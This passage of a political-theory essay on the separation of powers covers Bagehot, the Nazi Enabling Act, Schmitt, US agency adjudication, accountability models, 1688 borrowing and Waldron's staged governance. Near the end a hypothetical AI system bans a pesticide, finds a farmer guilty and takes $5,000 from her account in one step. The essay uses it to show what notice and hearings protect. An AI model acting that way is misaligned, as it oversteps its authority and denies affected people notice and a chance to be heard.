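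- **Dissolution.** A cabinet that loses the support of the Commons can take the quarrel to the voters, who may side with either.
- **Opposition.** A rival party has the recognized job of criticizing the government, and hopes to replace it.
- **Debate and the press.** People follow a debate closely when it may bring down a government. Bagehot thought American newspapers were worse than English ones because nothing they printed could remove a president before his term was up.

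The fusion also did not extend to the courts. Since 1701 British judges had held office during good behaviour, and the Crown could not dismiss one unless both houses of Parliament asked it to. A motorist fined under a law that the cabinet had written and pushed through Parliament could still take her case to a judge the cabinet could not dismiss.

Bagehot's case has weak points. He compared Britain in fairly quiet decades with the United States during and just after a civil war. His cabinet met in secret and normally kept no minutes, which is hard to reconcile with his praise for public scrutiny. Above all, his argument depended on members of parliament being willing to bring down their own leaders. Parties have since become much more disciplined, so a government with a solid majority seldom has to fear dismissal between elections. Britain must then rely more on its other checks, but its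 courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

### The Enabling Act

On 24 March 1933, less than two months after Hitler became chancellor, Germany also gave lawmaking power to its cabinet. The change needed a two-thirds majority in the Reichstag, the elected parliament, and his government did not have one.

The Nazis got the votes for the Enabling Act by force and by bargaining. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, they kept all 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats, and stationed SA and SS paramilitaries in the chamber. They won over the Catholic Centre Party by promising to respect the Church, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*. The Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* puts the vote at 444 to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against.

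The Enabling Act has five articles, printed in full in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act*. It let the cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. But those laws could not affect the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber of the federal states, as institutions, and the president's powers stayed as they were. The act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet took office.

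Madison would have called these parchment barriers, and they did not last long:

- **14 July 1933:** The cabinet banned the founding of new parties. By the end of the year the Nazi party was the only one left.
- **14 February 1934:** The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat.
- **30 June to 2 July 1934:** Hitler had scores of people murdered in the purge known as the Night of the Long Knives.
- **3 July 1934:** A cabinet law declared the killings lawful.
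- **13 July 1934:** Hitler told the Reichstag that he had acted as the supreme judge of the German people.
- **1 August 1934:** The cabinet merged the presidency with the office of chancellor, and the merger took effect when President Hindenburg died the next day.

The Reichstag, by then entirely Nazi, renewed the Enabling Act in 1937 and 1939. In 1943 Hitler decreed that it would stay in force permanently (German History in Documents and Images, *Extension of the "Enabling Act"*). The Allies repealed it in September 1945.

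The law of 3 July 1934 was possible only because executive and lawmaking powers had been merged. Hitler had ordered the killings as head of the executive, and within days his own cabinet used its lawmaking power to make them legal. This reversed the order Montesquieu had expected, in which the tyrannical law comes before the tyrannical act.

### The leader as judge

Carl Schmitt, a prominent law professor and the editor of a leading legal journal, went further than the cabinet. In an article of 1 August 1934, he argued that nobody had needed to legalize the killings. "The real Führer is always a judge," he wrote. He called the purge "true judging" and said it was not subject to law because it was itself the highest form of justice. *Carl Schmitt's Ultimate Emergency* (Vagts, 2012) translates the article in full.

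Schmitt gives two main reasons. First, he claims that the German Empire collapsed in 1918 because its officials had been too worried about legal procedure to deal with mutineers and traitors. Vagts identifies this as part of the "stab-in-the-back" myth, and points out that the army had lost the war and asked the government to make peace. Second, Schmitt says that anyone who wants judges to be independent of the leader must want them to lead the opposition or serve as its tool. In the new state, legislation, government and justice would no longer "check each other mistrustfully", and the courts would have no say in disputes over whether Hitler had authorized a particular killing.

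Schmitt's argument about judges works only if a judge must always take a side. He never considers one who rules against the government in one case and for it in the next because the evidence differs. The purge shows why such a judge is needed. Vagts reports that nobody ever produced evidence of the plot Hitler claimed to be stopping, and that the squads killed some men by mistake because their names resembled those on the list. Even a short hearing could have revealed these mistakes before the men were killed.

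Nazi Germany put Schmitt's theory into practice. In 1947 an American court at Nuremberg, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, tried a group of Nazi judges and justice officials. It found that one of the two principles governing the justice ministry was Hitler's absolute power "to enact, enforce, and adjudicate law". The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 3* includes evidence about a Jewish man named Luftgas, whom a court had sentenced to two and a half years in prison for hoarding eggs. On 25 October 1941 Hitler's chancellery told the ministry that Hitler wanted Luftgas sentenced to death. Four days later the official running the ministry replied that he had handed Luftgas to the secret police for execution.

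Nazi Germany never formally abolished its courts or their independence. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* cites Ernst Fraenkel's idea of a "dual state", in which ordinary courts went on settling civil and commercial disputes while Hitler's will prevailed wherever it mattered to him. Some judges ruled against the authorities. In November 1941 one ruled in favour of about 500 Jews whom a food office had fined for applying for a coffee ration. The following year the justice minister cited the case in a confidential letter to judges as an example of what not to do. After a court in Lüneburg showed some leniency to a Polish farmhand, Hitler complained, and within days the ministry replaced all three judges.

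In April 1942 Hitler threatened to remove judges who did not understand "the demand of the hour", and the Reichstag confirmed that existing law did not bind him. Rudolf Oeschey, a judge later tried at Nuremberg, wrote to his brother that under such a system "the office of judge is naturally abolished". But the courts kept their buildings, their staff and much of their ordinary work.

### Agencies that write rules, prosecute and judge

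American agencies combine the three functions more openly, but each covers a narrow subject. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, writes rules on what companies must tell investors. Its staff investigate suspected breaches, and its commissioners decide whether to bring a case. The commissioners could then send the case to one of the agency's own judges and hear any appeal themselves.

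Congress tried to make such arrangements fair with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which separates roles within an agency. In formal hearings, an official who has investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide it or advise whoever does. The hearing judge may not work under the investigators or discuss disputed facts privately with one side. The act also gave a body outside the agency control over these judges' pay and dismissal, which addresses one of the founders' worries.

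The separation between prosecuting and deciding does not extend to the heads of an agency, who may vote to bring a case and later decide it. LSU Law Center's *Agency Head* explains that isolating them may be impossible in practice because their duties are so broad.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution requires more than this in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A Wisconsin medical board of practising doctors had investigated a physician, Duane Larkin, and then announced a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a body may investigate and judge the same case unless there is further sign of bias, such as a financial interest in the result. Anyone who objects must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity" in the people who decide.

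That presumption is hard to reconcile with Madison's design for government, which assumed that officials are not angels. *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) also cast some doubt on the presumption. The Supreme Court held that a state judge should not have taken part in a case because he had earlier, as a prosecutor, approved seeking the death penalty against the same defendant. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that the decision raises a substantial question about agencies, although the Court did not mention them.

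Two rulings in June 2024 moved some of the agencies' power to the courts. The first was the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy and his investment firm of fraud in 2013, tried the case before its own judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court held, by six votes to three, that anyone facing a civil penalty for securities fraud has a right to a jury trial in federal court. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *What SEC v. Jarkesy Means for the Future of Agency Adjudication* quotes the majority's statement that letting the executive act as prosecutor, judge and jury would be "the very opposite of the separation of powers".

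Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, cited a report that the SEC had won about 90 per cent of its contested cases before its own judges, against 69 per cent in court. The gap suggests that the SEC had an advantage before its own judges, though it chose where to bring each case and may have kept the easier ones for them. The ruling changed less at the SEC than one might expect, because the agency had been taking nearly all its contested cases to court since 2018, according to Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Decision in SEC v. Jarkesy Limits the SEC's Ability*. The law firm expected a larger effect on other agencies.

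The next day, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 case that had required judges to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Court told judges to use their own judgment about what a law means. In *Chevron*, the environmental agency had said that a "source" of air pollution could mean a whole factory, not just each piece of equipment in it, and its reading prevailed.

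Sunstein reads *Loper Bright* as less drastic than it sounds, because judges may still give an agency's view great weight, especially on technical matters. Congress may also leave a choice to the agency, for example by telling it to set a "reasonable" limit. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that many gaps in statutes raise policy questions, which agencies know more about than judges do. Her objection reflects the same concern as Sunstein's rule against lawmaking by courts. Taking power from a body that combines functions can give another body work it is poorly suited to do.

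Neither ruling ended the combination of powers. Agencies still write binding rules, and the Social Security Administration still decides disputes over benefits. Sunstein accepts this as long as independent courts can check that an agency has followed the law and has a sound basis for its findings of fact.

### What made some mergers survivable

The British and American mergers have both lasted for generations. In each, people who did not depend on the merged body could still remove it or reverse what it did. The Commons could dismiss a cabinet, and voters could replace the Commons at an election. Congress can rewrite an agency's powers or cut its budget, and a court can throw out its decisions. An agency's powers also cover a limited subject, so the SEC can ruin a fund manager but does not control the army or elections.

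After August 1934, Germany had nobody left in that position. The Reichstag had also given the executive lawmaking power through two enabling acts during the economic crisis of 1923, but both lapsed within months, so merging the two powers alone does not explain this. Rival parties could still refuse to renew the acts in 1923, but none were left when the 1933 enabling act came up for renewal in 1937.

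These are only three cases, and they differ in many ways besides their constitutions. Hitler set out to become a dictator, and his government began arresting opponents before the Enabling Act passed. The act was therefore both a result and a cause of tyranny, and Germany's experience cannot show that a well-meaning government would become tyrannical if it merged the same powers.

The cases more firmly support Montesquieu's view that the power to judge is the one rulers should not hold. Britain let its cabinet dominate lawmaking but kept its judges independent. American agencies judge cases every day, but independent courts can review their decisions. Germany under Hitler also kept its courts, which could still reach lawful verdicts in cases about eggs or coffee. But the officials who had to carry out those verdicts took orders from Hitler, and he could replace the judges.

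## Models and data on whether divided government restrains rulers

Britain, Germany and the American agencies differ in too many ways to show how much restraint comes from divided power and how much from elections, parties or luck. Economists have tried to separate these causes with simple models that start with a ruler whom voters can dismiss, then add institutions one at a time. Other scholars have looked for the effects of divided power in records of debt, mass killing and democratic collapse.

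### What it costs to keep a ruler honest

Robert Barro in 1973 and John Ferejohn in 1986 developed the basic model of elections as a restraint on rulers. In it, a ruler controls a sum of money in every period and can spend it on the public or keep it. Voters cannot stop him from taking it, but they can dismiss him afterwards. *Introduction to Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (Acemoglu, 2017) works out how much voters must let him keep so that he would rather stay in office than take everything.

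Call the sum he could take R. He cares less about the next period than about this one, and values it at δ times as much, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If he takes everything, he gets R once and loses his job. If he keeps a smaller amount k each period, he stays in office, and his income is worth

k + δk + δ²k + … = k / (1 − δ)

He behaves only if this is at least R, so k must be at least (1 − δ)R. With R = 100 and δ = 0.8, the minimum is 20, and the public gets the other 80.

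A ruler whom voters cannot remove takes 100 in every period, because he faces no penalty for it. The difference of 80 comes entirely from the threat of dismissal, since both rulers are equally selfish in the model.

The threat works better on a patient ruler. If δ is 0.95, voters need to leave him only 5, but if it is 0.5 they must leave him 50. A ruler in his last permitted term has no future in office to lose, so he takes everything. Acemoglu's version also includes the pleasure of holding office. If that is worth 10 a period, voters need to leave the ruler only 12 instead of 20, and if it is worth 25 they need to leave him nothing. This somewhat supports Madison's reliance on ambition, since a ruler who loves the job has more to lose.

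Two complications weaken the result. First, voters often cannot tell whether services are poor because the ruler stole the money or because times are hard. Second, if voters demand too much, the ruler will often gain more by taking everything and leaving, and if they demand too little, they get little even from a ruler who behaves.

The other problem is that voters' threat to replace the ruler may not be credible. Every possible successor in the basic model is just as selfish, so if an election is any burden to voters, they have no reason to hold one. Acemoglu addresses this by letting rulers differ in ability. Voters then use past results to estimate the incumbent's ability, and replace him when they expect a newcomer to do better.

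Some politicians behave roughly as the model implies. Acemoglu reports a study by Besley and Case, who found that US governors barred from running again raised taxes and spending. Democratic governors accounted for the effect. Ferraz and Finan used random audits of Brazilian mayors to compare those whose corruption was revealed just before an election with equally corrupt mayors whose audits were released just after it. Voters punished the first group more, especially in places with more local radio stations.

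In 1983, Argentina randomly gave 254 members of its lower house terms of two or four years. Dal Bó and Rossi found that the members with shorter terms did less work, as measured by attendance, committee work, speeches and bills, even though they had to face the voters sooner. More frequent elections therefore do not automatically make politicians work harder.

### Adding a second body

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, asked what voters gain if an executive and a legislature share power. They concluded that dividing power helps only if the two bodies have conflicting interests and neither can set policy without the other's agreement.

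Voters can be worse off than under one ruler if two branches of government don't need each other's agreement. Suppose that a president and an assembly can each empty the treasury without asking the other. Voters must give both of them a reason to leave it alone, which costs 20 each, or 40 in all. Persson, Roland and Tabellini call this a "common pool" problem in *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of the work. Vile's pure doctrine has the same weakness.

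Requiring both bodies to sign is not enough either. If they get on well, they can agree to take the 100 together, so voters must still leave them a total of 20.

Dividing power among more people can even increase how much they take. Acemoglu (2017), in *Introduction to Political Economy Lecture 11*, models an assembly of three members, each elected by a different district. One of them, chosen at random, proposes the whole budget and needs one other vote to pass it. With δ = 0.8, the politicians take about 27 per cent of the country's income, compared with 20 per cent for a single ruler. Only two members have to share the proceeds of a theft, while the rewards of staying in office are spread over all three, so those two have less to lose by stealing.

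The voters also undercut one another. Voters in each of the two districts without the proposer want their member to be in the winning pair, so they lower their demands until they ask for no special spending at all. Any such spending goes to the proposer's district.

Now suppose that one body sets the size of the budget and the other decides how to spend it, and that each needs the other's consent. The first body has no reason to raise more than the country needs, because the other would decide where the extra money went. If public services cost 60, a budget of 75 is enough. The most that anyone can steal is then 75, so the politicians will provide the services instead of stealing the budget if they can keep the 15 left over. Citizens keep the other 25 as untaxed income.

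Two bodies can also help reveal hidden information, since both know what services cost and each has some reason to expose the other's excuses. But all these gains disappear if the bodies make a private deal. Persson and colleagues thought this was a particular risk in parliamentary systems, where the executive and the legislative majority need each other to stay in power.

These models explain theft from the public better than they explain tyranny, because they assume that all voters want honest government and only need a way to get it. If most voters want their ruler to persecute a minority, the threat of dismissal gives him a reason to do it, and a second body that answers to the same majority may well approve.

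### Party loyalty

*Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argued that the conflict of interest between Congress and the president is mostly a conflict between parties. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* described the view it attacked as orthodoxy that schoolchildren can recite. Pildes repeated the argument in a 2007 lecture. The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarized his view as being that parties, more than branches, compete for control of the government.

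Madison expected senators to defend the Senate, but he wrote before the United States had organized national parties. Levinson and Pildes reply that a modern senator's career depends far more on the party than on the Senate. Senators are more likely to be re-elected if a president of their party succeeds, so they usually gain more by helping the president than by defending the Senate. The branches tend to cooperate when one party holds the presidency and both houses, and they fight when control is split, so the United States alternates between two quite different systems of government under one constitution.

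In the economic model's terms, two bodies controlled by the same party can act as one. The constitution still requires both to agree, but their interests no longer conflict. Levinson and Pildes therefore considered giving the minority party, which has a motive to check the government, more power to investigate it.

The argument has become stronger as the parties have moved apart. *Why the Center Does Not Hold* (Pildes 2011) described a degree of partisan conflict unseen in the United States since the late nineteenth century. The argument also applies to other countries. Stephen Gardbaum extends it to every form of government in an article whose abstract Election Law Blog reprinted. He adds that the voting method matters because it shapes the party system. One party will seldom control the whole government in a country whose voting rules produce coalitions.

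One reply is that rival parties need separate institutions to check each other. In 2018, halfway through President Trump's first term, the Democrats won the House of Representatives, which gave them the power to investigate and impeach him. In the system Bagehot described, a party that won a majority in the Commons normally took over the government too, so it did not need to use the Commons against a rival in office. But the Senate's vote in 2020 supports Levinson and Pildes, because only one Republican voted to convict Trump on either charge.

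Officials have also resisted presidents of their own party. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked a Senate with a large Democratic majority to let him add up to six judges to the Supreme Court, and the Senate blocked the plan. In 1952 the Court made Harry Truman give up the steel mills he had seized, although he and Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices. The Senate example is weaker than it looks, because the Democrats of 1937 included many southern conservatives who already opposed much of Roosevelt's programme. The steel case is harder to explain by party, and it suggests that the thesis fits Congress better than it fits judges who hold their posts for life.

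*Separation of Powers? Or Separation of Parties?*, a 2021 essay on the website The Constitutionalist, accepts that parties check each other but treats this as a poor substitute for the separation of powers. It argues that members of Congress who object to presidential power only when the other party holds the presidency are not protecting Congress, because they will hand the power back when their own party wins.

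### Politics as the real restraint

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that neither Congress nor the courts can do much to control a modern president, and that politics restrains presidents far more than law does.

They argue partly that a crisis develops faster than a legislature can study it, and that the executive knows more about it than anyone else. Within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress authorized the president to use force against those responsible. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, although the House rejected the first version. Courts usually act later still, and judges hesitate to overrule officials while people are frightened. The laws that govern agencies also contain enough exceptions and vague standards to let a determined executive do most of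 what it wants.

They also attack the reasoning of *The Federalist 51*. Defending Congress's powers benefits every member, but the burden falls on whoever does it, so each would rather leave it to somebody else. Even if members did fight for their branch, the resulting balance would not necessarily be good for the public.

Posner and Vermeule argue that presidents are still constrained because they need votes, allies in Congress and a public that believes what they say. A president who isn't trusted gets little done, so he has an incentive to limit his own power, for instance by publishing his reasons or giving important jobs to members of the other party, as Roosevelt did in 1940 when he put Republicans in charge of the army and navy departments. Posner and Vermeule add that dictatorship is unlikely in a country as rich and well educated as the United States, and that fear of it does harm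 by denying presidents powers they could use well.

Critics of Posner and Vermeule, including Pildes in a 2012 review of their book, answer that law and politics are hard to separate. A court ruling that a president has broken the law often reduces his public support. Truman gave the steel mills back as soon as the Court ruled against him. Posner and Vermeule could reply that he was too unpopular to defy the Court, but he faced that choice only because the Court had ruled.

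Elections also depend on law, because somebody has to decide who may stand, count the votes and make the loser leave. In the basic model, a ruler takes 20 if he can be removed and 100 if he can't, so the political restraint is only as strong as the rules that keep him removable. The model also assumes that the ruler needs other people's cooperation, and AI may reduce that need.

### Why voters remove checks

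If checks limit what a ruler can steal, voters ought to want as many as possible. Yet Venezuelans, Ecuadorians and Bolivians all voted for constitutions that strengthened their presidents:

| Country and date | Share in favour | What the president gained |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, December 1999 | 72% | A single-chamber legislature and more legislative power, above all over the economy and finance |
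| Ecuador, September 2008 | 64% | A single-chamber legislature, control of monetary policy, power to suspend the legislature, and the right to run for two more terms |
| Bolivia, January 2009 | 61% | Significantly wider powers, and an end to the one-term limit |

Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, argue that voters who removed these checks may have acted sensibly. In their model, most voters are poor and want the president to tax the rich and share out the money, but a small rich elite may be able to bribe him not to. Checks and balances stop the president from stealing public money, but they also make him cheaper to bribe, because he then gets nothing from his office.

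Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing out the tax money is worth 30 to poor voters and that an unchecked president steals 10 of it, leaving them a certain 20. A checked president steals nothing, so they get the full 30 unless the elite bribes him, in which case they get nothing. On average, the voters do better keeping the checks if the chance of a bribe is less than one in three, and removing them if it is greater.

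The argument applies to countries with weak institutions, where bribery and private influence are serious worries. Acemoglu and colleagues expect checks to be rarer where the elite is well organized and where inequality is high, because high inequality gives the poor more to gain from redistribution. Reformers in all three countries complained that an "oligarchy" was using the legislature or the separation of powers to keep control. But the economists point out that the presidents never openly said checks would make them cheaper to bribe.

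Forteza and Pereyra (2017) offer the simpler explanation that voters loosen checks when they believe the checks are blocking reforms the country needs. They observe that some of the Latin American presidents who won such support wanted freer markets, while others wanted the opposite. This is hard to explain with a theory based on redistribution to the poor, and it favours their explanation in at least some cases. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2024), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants choosing between decision rules with and without checks were more likely to weaken the checks when the legislature was blocking a reform.

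Neither explanation shows that the voters were right. Forteza and Pereyra's *Separation of Powers with Ideological Parties* presents another model, which suggests that checks clearly benefit voters when politics is highly polarized and there is little competition for power. Supporters of the dominant party may be most impatient with checks under these same conditions.

The model in which removing checks is sensible also covers only one period. It compares a president who steals a little with one whom the elite might buy, and leaves out the chance that an unchecked president will later become impossible to remove. That omission matters in a case like Venezuela, where President Chávez won the right to rule by decree for a year in 2000, and for 18 months in 2007 and again in 2010. The opposition won the legislature in 2015, after his death, but the supreme court, which sided with the government,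 blocked its laws and briefly took over its powers in March 2017. Voters who accepted some theft in 1999 in return for redistribution had probably not agreed to let a court override a legislature they later elected.

### English borrowing after 1688

A ruler with undivided power also has trouble borrowing, because lenders know he can refuse to repay them. Acemoglu, in *Lecture Notes for Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, uses England's revolution of 1688 to explain why such a ruler may gain from limits on his own power. After driving out James II, Parliament changed the constitution instead of simply threatening the next king. Acemoglu argues that a king who keeps the power to seize property cannot credibly promise not to use it, and that Parliament's supporters might be weaker next time. A lasting change in who holds power makes the promise more credible.

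Douglass North and Barry Weingast tested this argument in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) by comparing royal borrowing before and after the revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payment on much of his debt. After the revolution, the Crown could not raise taxes without Parliament, Parliament could examine how the Crown spent the money, and from 1701 the king could no longer dismiss judges at will.

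Lenders then became much more willing to lend to the government. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. More debt would normally mean higher interest rates, so North and Weingast concluded that lenders now trusted the government to repay.

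This comparison covers one country before and after one event, and much else changed at the same time. England went to war with France, improved its tax collection and founded the Bank of England. Gregory Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, studied returns on land and similar private assets between 1540 and 1800. If property had become much safer in 1688, investors should have accepted lower returns afterwards, but he found no sign of a break. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and moved mainly with wars.

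David Stasavage, studying the same period, found that the government borrowed more cheaply under the Whigs, the party to which many of its lenders belonged, and that its borrowing costs rose under the Tories. He argues that the new constitution was not enough by itself to reassure lenders, who also needed people in Parliament who shared their interests. His finding fits the condition in Persson and colleagues' model that the body with a veto must also have a motive to use it.

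Clark's evidence weakens broad claims about 1688 and economic growth more than it weakens the narrower claim about royal debt, since kings who respected private land had still defaulted on their lenders. The revolution probably helped make large-scale borrowing possible, but interest rates took too long to fall for the constitution to be the whole explanation.

### Killing and democratic collapse

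William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, assembled data on mass killings across the world from 1820 to 1998. They found that mass killings were less likely in countries with very high democracy scores. The risk did not fall steadily as scores rose, so a half-democratic country was not reliably safer than a dictatorship. In the twentieth century, though, improvements in democracy were associated with less deadly episodes.

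Limits on the chief executive and competitive elections both make up a large part of those scores, so the study cannot show which of them saves lives. Michael Colaresi and Sabine Carey looked at executive constraints separately in *To Kill or to Protect* (2008) and found that large security forces were associated with a higher risk of genocide only where the executive was unconstrained. This finding is closer to Montesquieu's fear of a ruler whom nobody could stop.

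Such studies have trouble separating cause from effect. As in Germany, weak constraints may be partly a symptom of what the rulers already intend.

Comparing countries before their democracies start to decline helps a little with this problem. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, asks experts to rate how far legislatures and courts restrain the executive in each country. The experts consider whether legislators question officials and investigate wrongdoing, whether judges decide independently, and whether the government obeys the courts.

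Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021), in *How Democracies Prevail*, used V-Dem data going back to 1900 to study when democracies decline and when they recover. They counted 59 periods of serious decline since 1993, which ended 36 democracies. Once a decline had begun, only about one democracy in five avoided collapse. Democracies with strong judicial constraints were more likely to avoid a decline and more likely to survive one. The study measured decline with an index of electoral democracy that excludes judicial constraints, so this result is not true by definition. But the ratings are expert judgments, and experts may rate a country's courts lower because they expect a decline.

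Richer democracies were less likely to start declining, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, but once a decline had begun, wealth did not clearly protect them from collapse.

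## The 2013 argument that power should act in separate stages

Most arguments for dividing power assume that somebody will behave badly. In Locke's argument, lawmakers exempt themselves from their own laws, and in the economists' model, the ruler steals as much as voters let him. Those arguments would be much weaker if people could trust their government completely. In his 2013 essay, Waldron looked for a reason to separate powers that would apply even then.

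Waldron gives two reasons for separating powers. The first is that lawmaking, judging and administration are different kinds of work, and people do each one worse when they treat it like another. The second is that a government shows people more respect when it acts on them in stages, with a general rule first, then a judgment on their case, and only then enforcement. Waldron calls this "articulated" governance, in the sense of having joints.

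### Three ways of thinking

Legislators ought to think in general terms. When they debate a pesticide ban, they should consider farms and rivers in general, not a particular farmer they would like to put out of business. Madison worried about American state legislatures that, after independence, passed measures to close one person's business or confiscate another's estate. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. Waldron objects to such laws partly because they deprive society of the general debate that an assembly exists to hold.

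A judge has to apply the law to the individual case, regardless of what the government would find convenient. Waldron mentions the Soviet practice of "telephone justice", in which powerful people rang judges to influence their decisions. His subtler British example is *Liversidge v Anderson*, a 1942 case about wartime detention in which Lord Atkin dissented and complained of judges who were "more executive minded than the executive". Judges can think like ministers even when they are independent, and Lord Atkin did not accuse his colleagues of taking bribes or orders.

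Waldron's *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* quotes the Victorian constitutional lawyer A.V. Dicey on why the two outlooks conflict. Dicey held that an official running public business must above all get it done efficiently, and could not do so under the rules that rightly restrain a judge.

Waldron has more trouble showing how the other branches spoil the executive's work. His examples are generals who say they cannot hold hearings on a battlefield, and officials who cannot act decisively because they have to debate everything as a parliament would. He admits that neither example is perfect.

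This part of Waldron's argument requires more than checks and balances. Suppose a legislature, a prosecutor and a court all agreed that one farmer deserved to lose her land. He would still object, because the legislature should not have been considering her case at all.

In *Democracy's IKEA*, a 2016 review of a book of Waldron's essays, the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that anyone can sort government work so neatly. He points to taxes that single out a small class of companies and to court rulings that transform the statute they interpret. His objection weakens the argument about ways of thinking more than the argument about stages, because a farmer who gets a hearing before a fine can answer, whatever we call the body that hears her.

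### Voltaire and the ten stages

Waldron borrows his main example from Dicey. The French writer Voltaire was lured away from a duke's table, and a nobleman's servants beat him while their master watched. When Voltaire complained, he was imprisoned in the Bastille.

The story is shocking because the beating was unjust, but Waldron asks what would still be wrong with it if Voltaire had deserved it. He thinks we would still want a law, passed well beforehand, that forbade what Voltaire did and made a beating the punishment. We would also want a hearing where he could face his accusers and give his side, then a formal decision about how and when to carry out the sentence, with time for an appeal. Waldron wants the government's power to pass through these steps so that Voltaire, or anyone else, can speak up along the way, even if the beating still goes ahead.

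He counts ten parts in the full process but does not number them, so one could draw the lines a little differently.

| Stage | What it gives the person affected |
|---|---|
| 1. The government identifies a kind of action it may want to take | An early sign that a rule may be coming |
| 2. Representatives debate it as general policy | A chance to object while the rule can still change |
| 3. They agree on clear wording and vote | A fixed text that she can hold officials to |
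| 4. The government announces the rule to the public and to the agencies that will apply it | Notice |
| 5. People absorb the rule and rearrange their affairs | Time to adjust |
| 6. Agencies fit the rule into their other work and plan inspections | Enforcement that follows a plan, not a whim |
| 7. An agency alleges a breach and starts a case | A definite accusation |
| 8. A court hears argument about the facts and about what the rule means | A chance to answer |
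| 9. The court decides | Reasons that respond to what she said |
| 10. Officials enforce the court's order | A penalty no heavier than the court set |

The fourth and fifth stages matter because most law works without officials stepping in. People learn the rule and change what they do. In his 2009 lecture *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*, Waldron contrasts this with using a cattle prod to herd cows. He draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that judging people by secret or backdated laws showed indifference to their "powers of self-determination".

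The hearing also respects the fact that the person has her own view of what happened. A dilapidated house has no view, so an official can decide what to do about it without a hearing. For a person, Waldron wants an independent judge, a lawyer and time to prepare, a chance to question witnesses and offer evidence, and some right of appeal.

In Waldron's view, even an elected ruler must act in separate stages. If a mayor wins a fair vote on a promise to ban a pesticide, the promise must still become a general rule, and courts must still apply that rule case by case. Jefferson feared that an elected assembly would become a despot, but Waldron's argument applies even to a leader who does exactly what the voters asked for.

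### The same fine in ten stages and in one

A hypothetical city finds traces of a pesticide in its wells. In January a councillor proposes a ban. Growers tell the council they have already bought their spring supplies, so the council sets the ban to begin on 1 September. The ban passes in March, and the city writes to every farm. Most farms switch to another product. Inspectors decide to test the fields nearest the wells first, and in October they find fresh residue on one of them. The city asks a court for a fine of $5,000. The farmer says the wind carried the spray from her neighbour's land. The judge points out that the residue is heaviest in the middle of her field, rejects her explanation and orders her to pay.

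A single AI system could do all of this in one step, and governments have already used software that skipped some of these stages. One evening in October, the system concludes from well samples, satellite pictures and sales records that the pesticide is dangerous enough to forbid, that this farmer has just sprayed it, and that $5,000 is the right penalty. It takes the money from her account and sends her a message explaining why. If the system is right on every point, and a council and a court would have reached the same answers, she pays the same amount for spraying the same chemical as she would have under them.

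In the first version, she had known about the ban for months and sprayed anyway, so the fine was a response to her choice. In the second, she sprayed as she did every autumn, without knowing about the ban. She lost $5,000 in both versions, but in the second the fine was more like a loss from bad weather than a punishment.

The farmer's neighbours are worse off too, because they have to learn the rule from her punishment. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham imagined a cadi, a judge in the Ottoman Empire, who finds a baker's bread short of weight and has him hanged. Bentham allowed that this makes a sort of law for other bakers, but in the farmer's case the other growers have to guess what she did wrong. She may have used the wrong product, used too much of it, or sprayed too close to a well, and a careful grower will avoid all three. In the first version, most farms obeyed the ban before an inspector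 visited them because they knew what it prohibited.

Nobody has answered the farmer's story about the wind. The story was false, so hearing it would not have changed the result, but she cannot know whether the system would have got it right if the story had been true. Readers know the fine is correct because the example stipulates it, while the farmer can only rely on the system that fined her.

Notice is the strongest part of Waldron's case, because however accurate the system was, the farmer could not have obeyed a rule that did not yet exist. The hearing matters less when nobody disputes the facts. Someone who cares only about results could reply that the farmer lost nothing by missing a hearing she would have lost, and saved a lawyer's bill. That is partly right, since most people who get a speeding fine pay it without asking for a hearing, and few feel insulted by the state. But they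 could have asked for one, and often the only way to find out whether somebody disputes the facts is to offer a hearing.

### Could one body do it all?

The AI system could give notice without three institutions. It could announce the ban in March, wait until September, accuse the farmer in October and listen to her before deciding.

Waldron thinks that even Hobbes's sovereign does better to govern in separate stages. Hobbes had a practical reason for announcing laws in advance, since preventing quarrels is easier than calming them. Waldron also accepts that an agency may both write and enforce rules if it keeps the two processes separate and, where possible, assigns them to different staff.

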